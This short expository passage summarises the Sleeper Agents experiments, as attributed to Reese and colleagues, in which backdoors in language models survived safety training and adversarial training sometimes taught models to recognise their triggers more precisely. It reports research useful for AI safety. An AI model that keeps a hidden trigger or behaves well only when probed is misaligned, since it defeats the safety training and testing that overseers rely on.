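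In language models, retraining can even make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, meant to remove the unwanted behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on inputs that merely resembled the trigger while the real trigger still worked.
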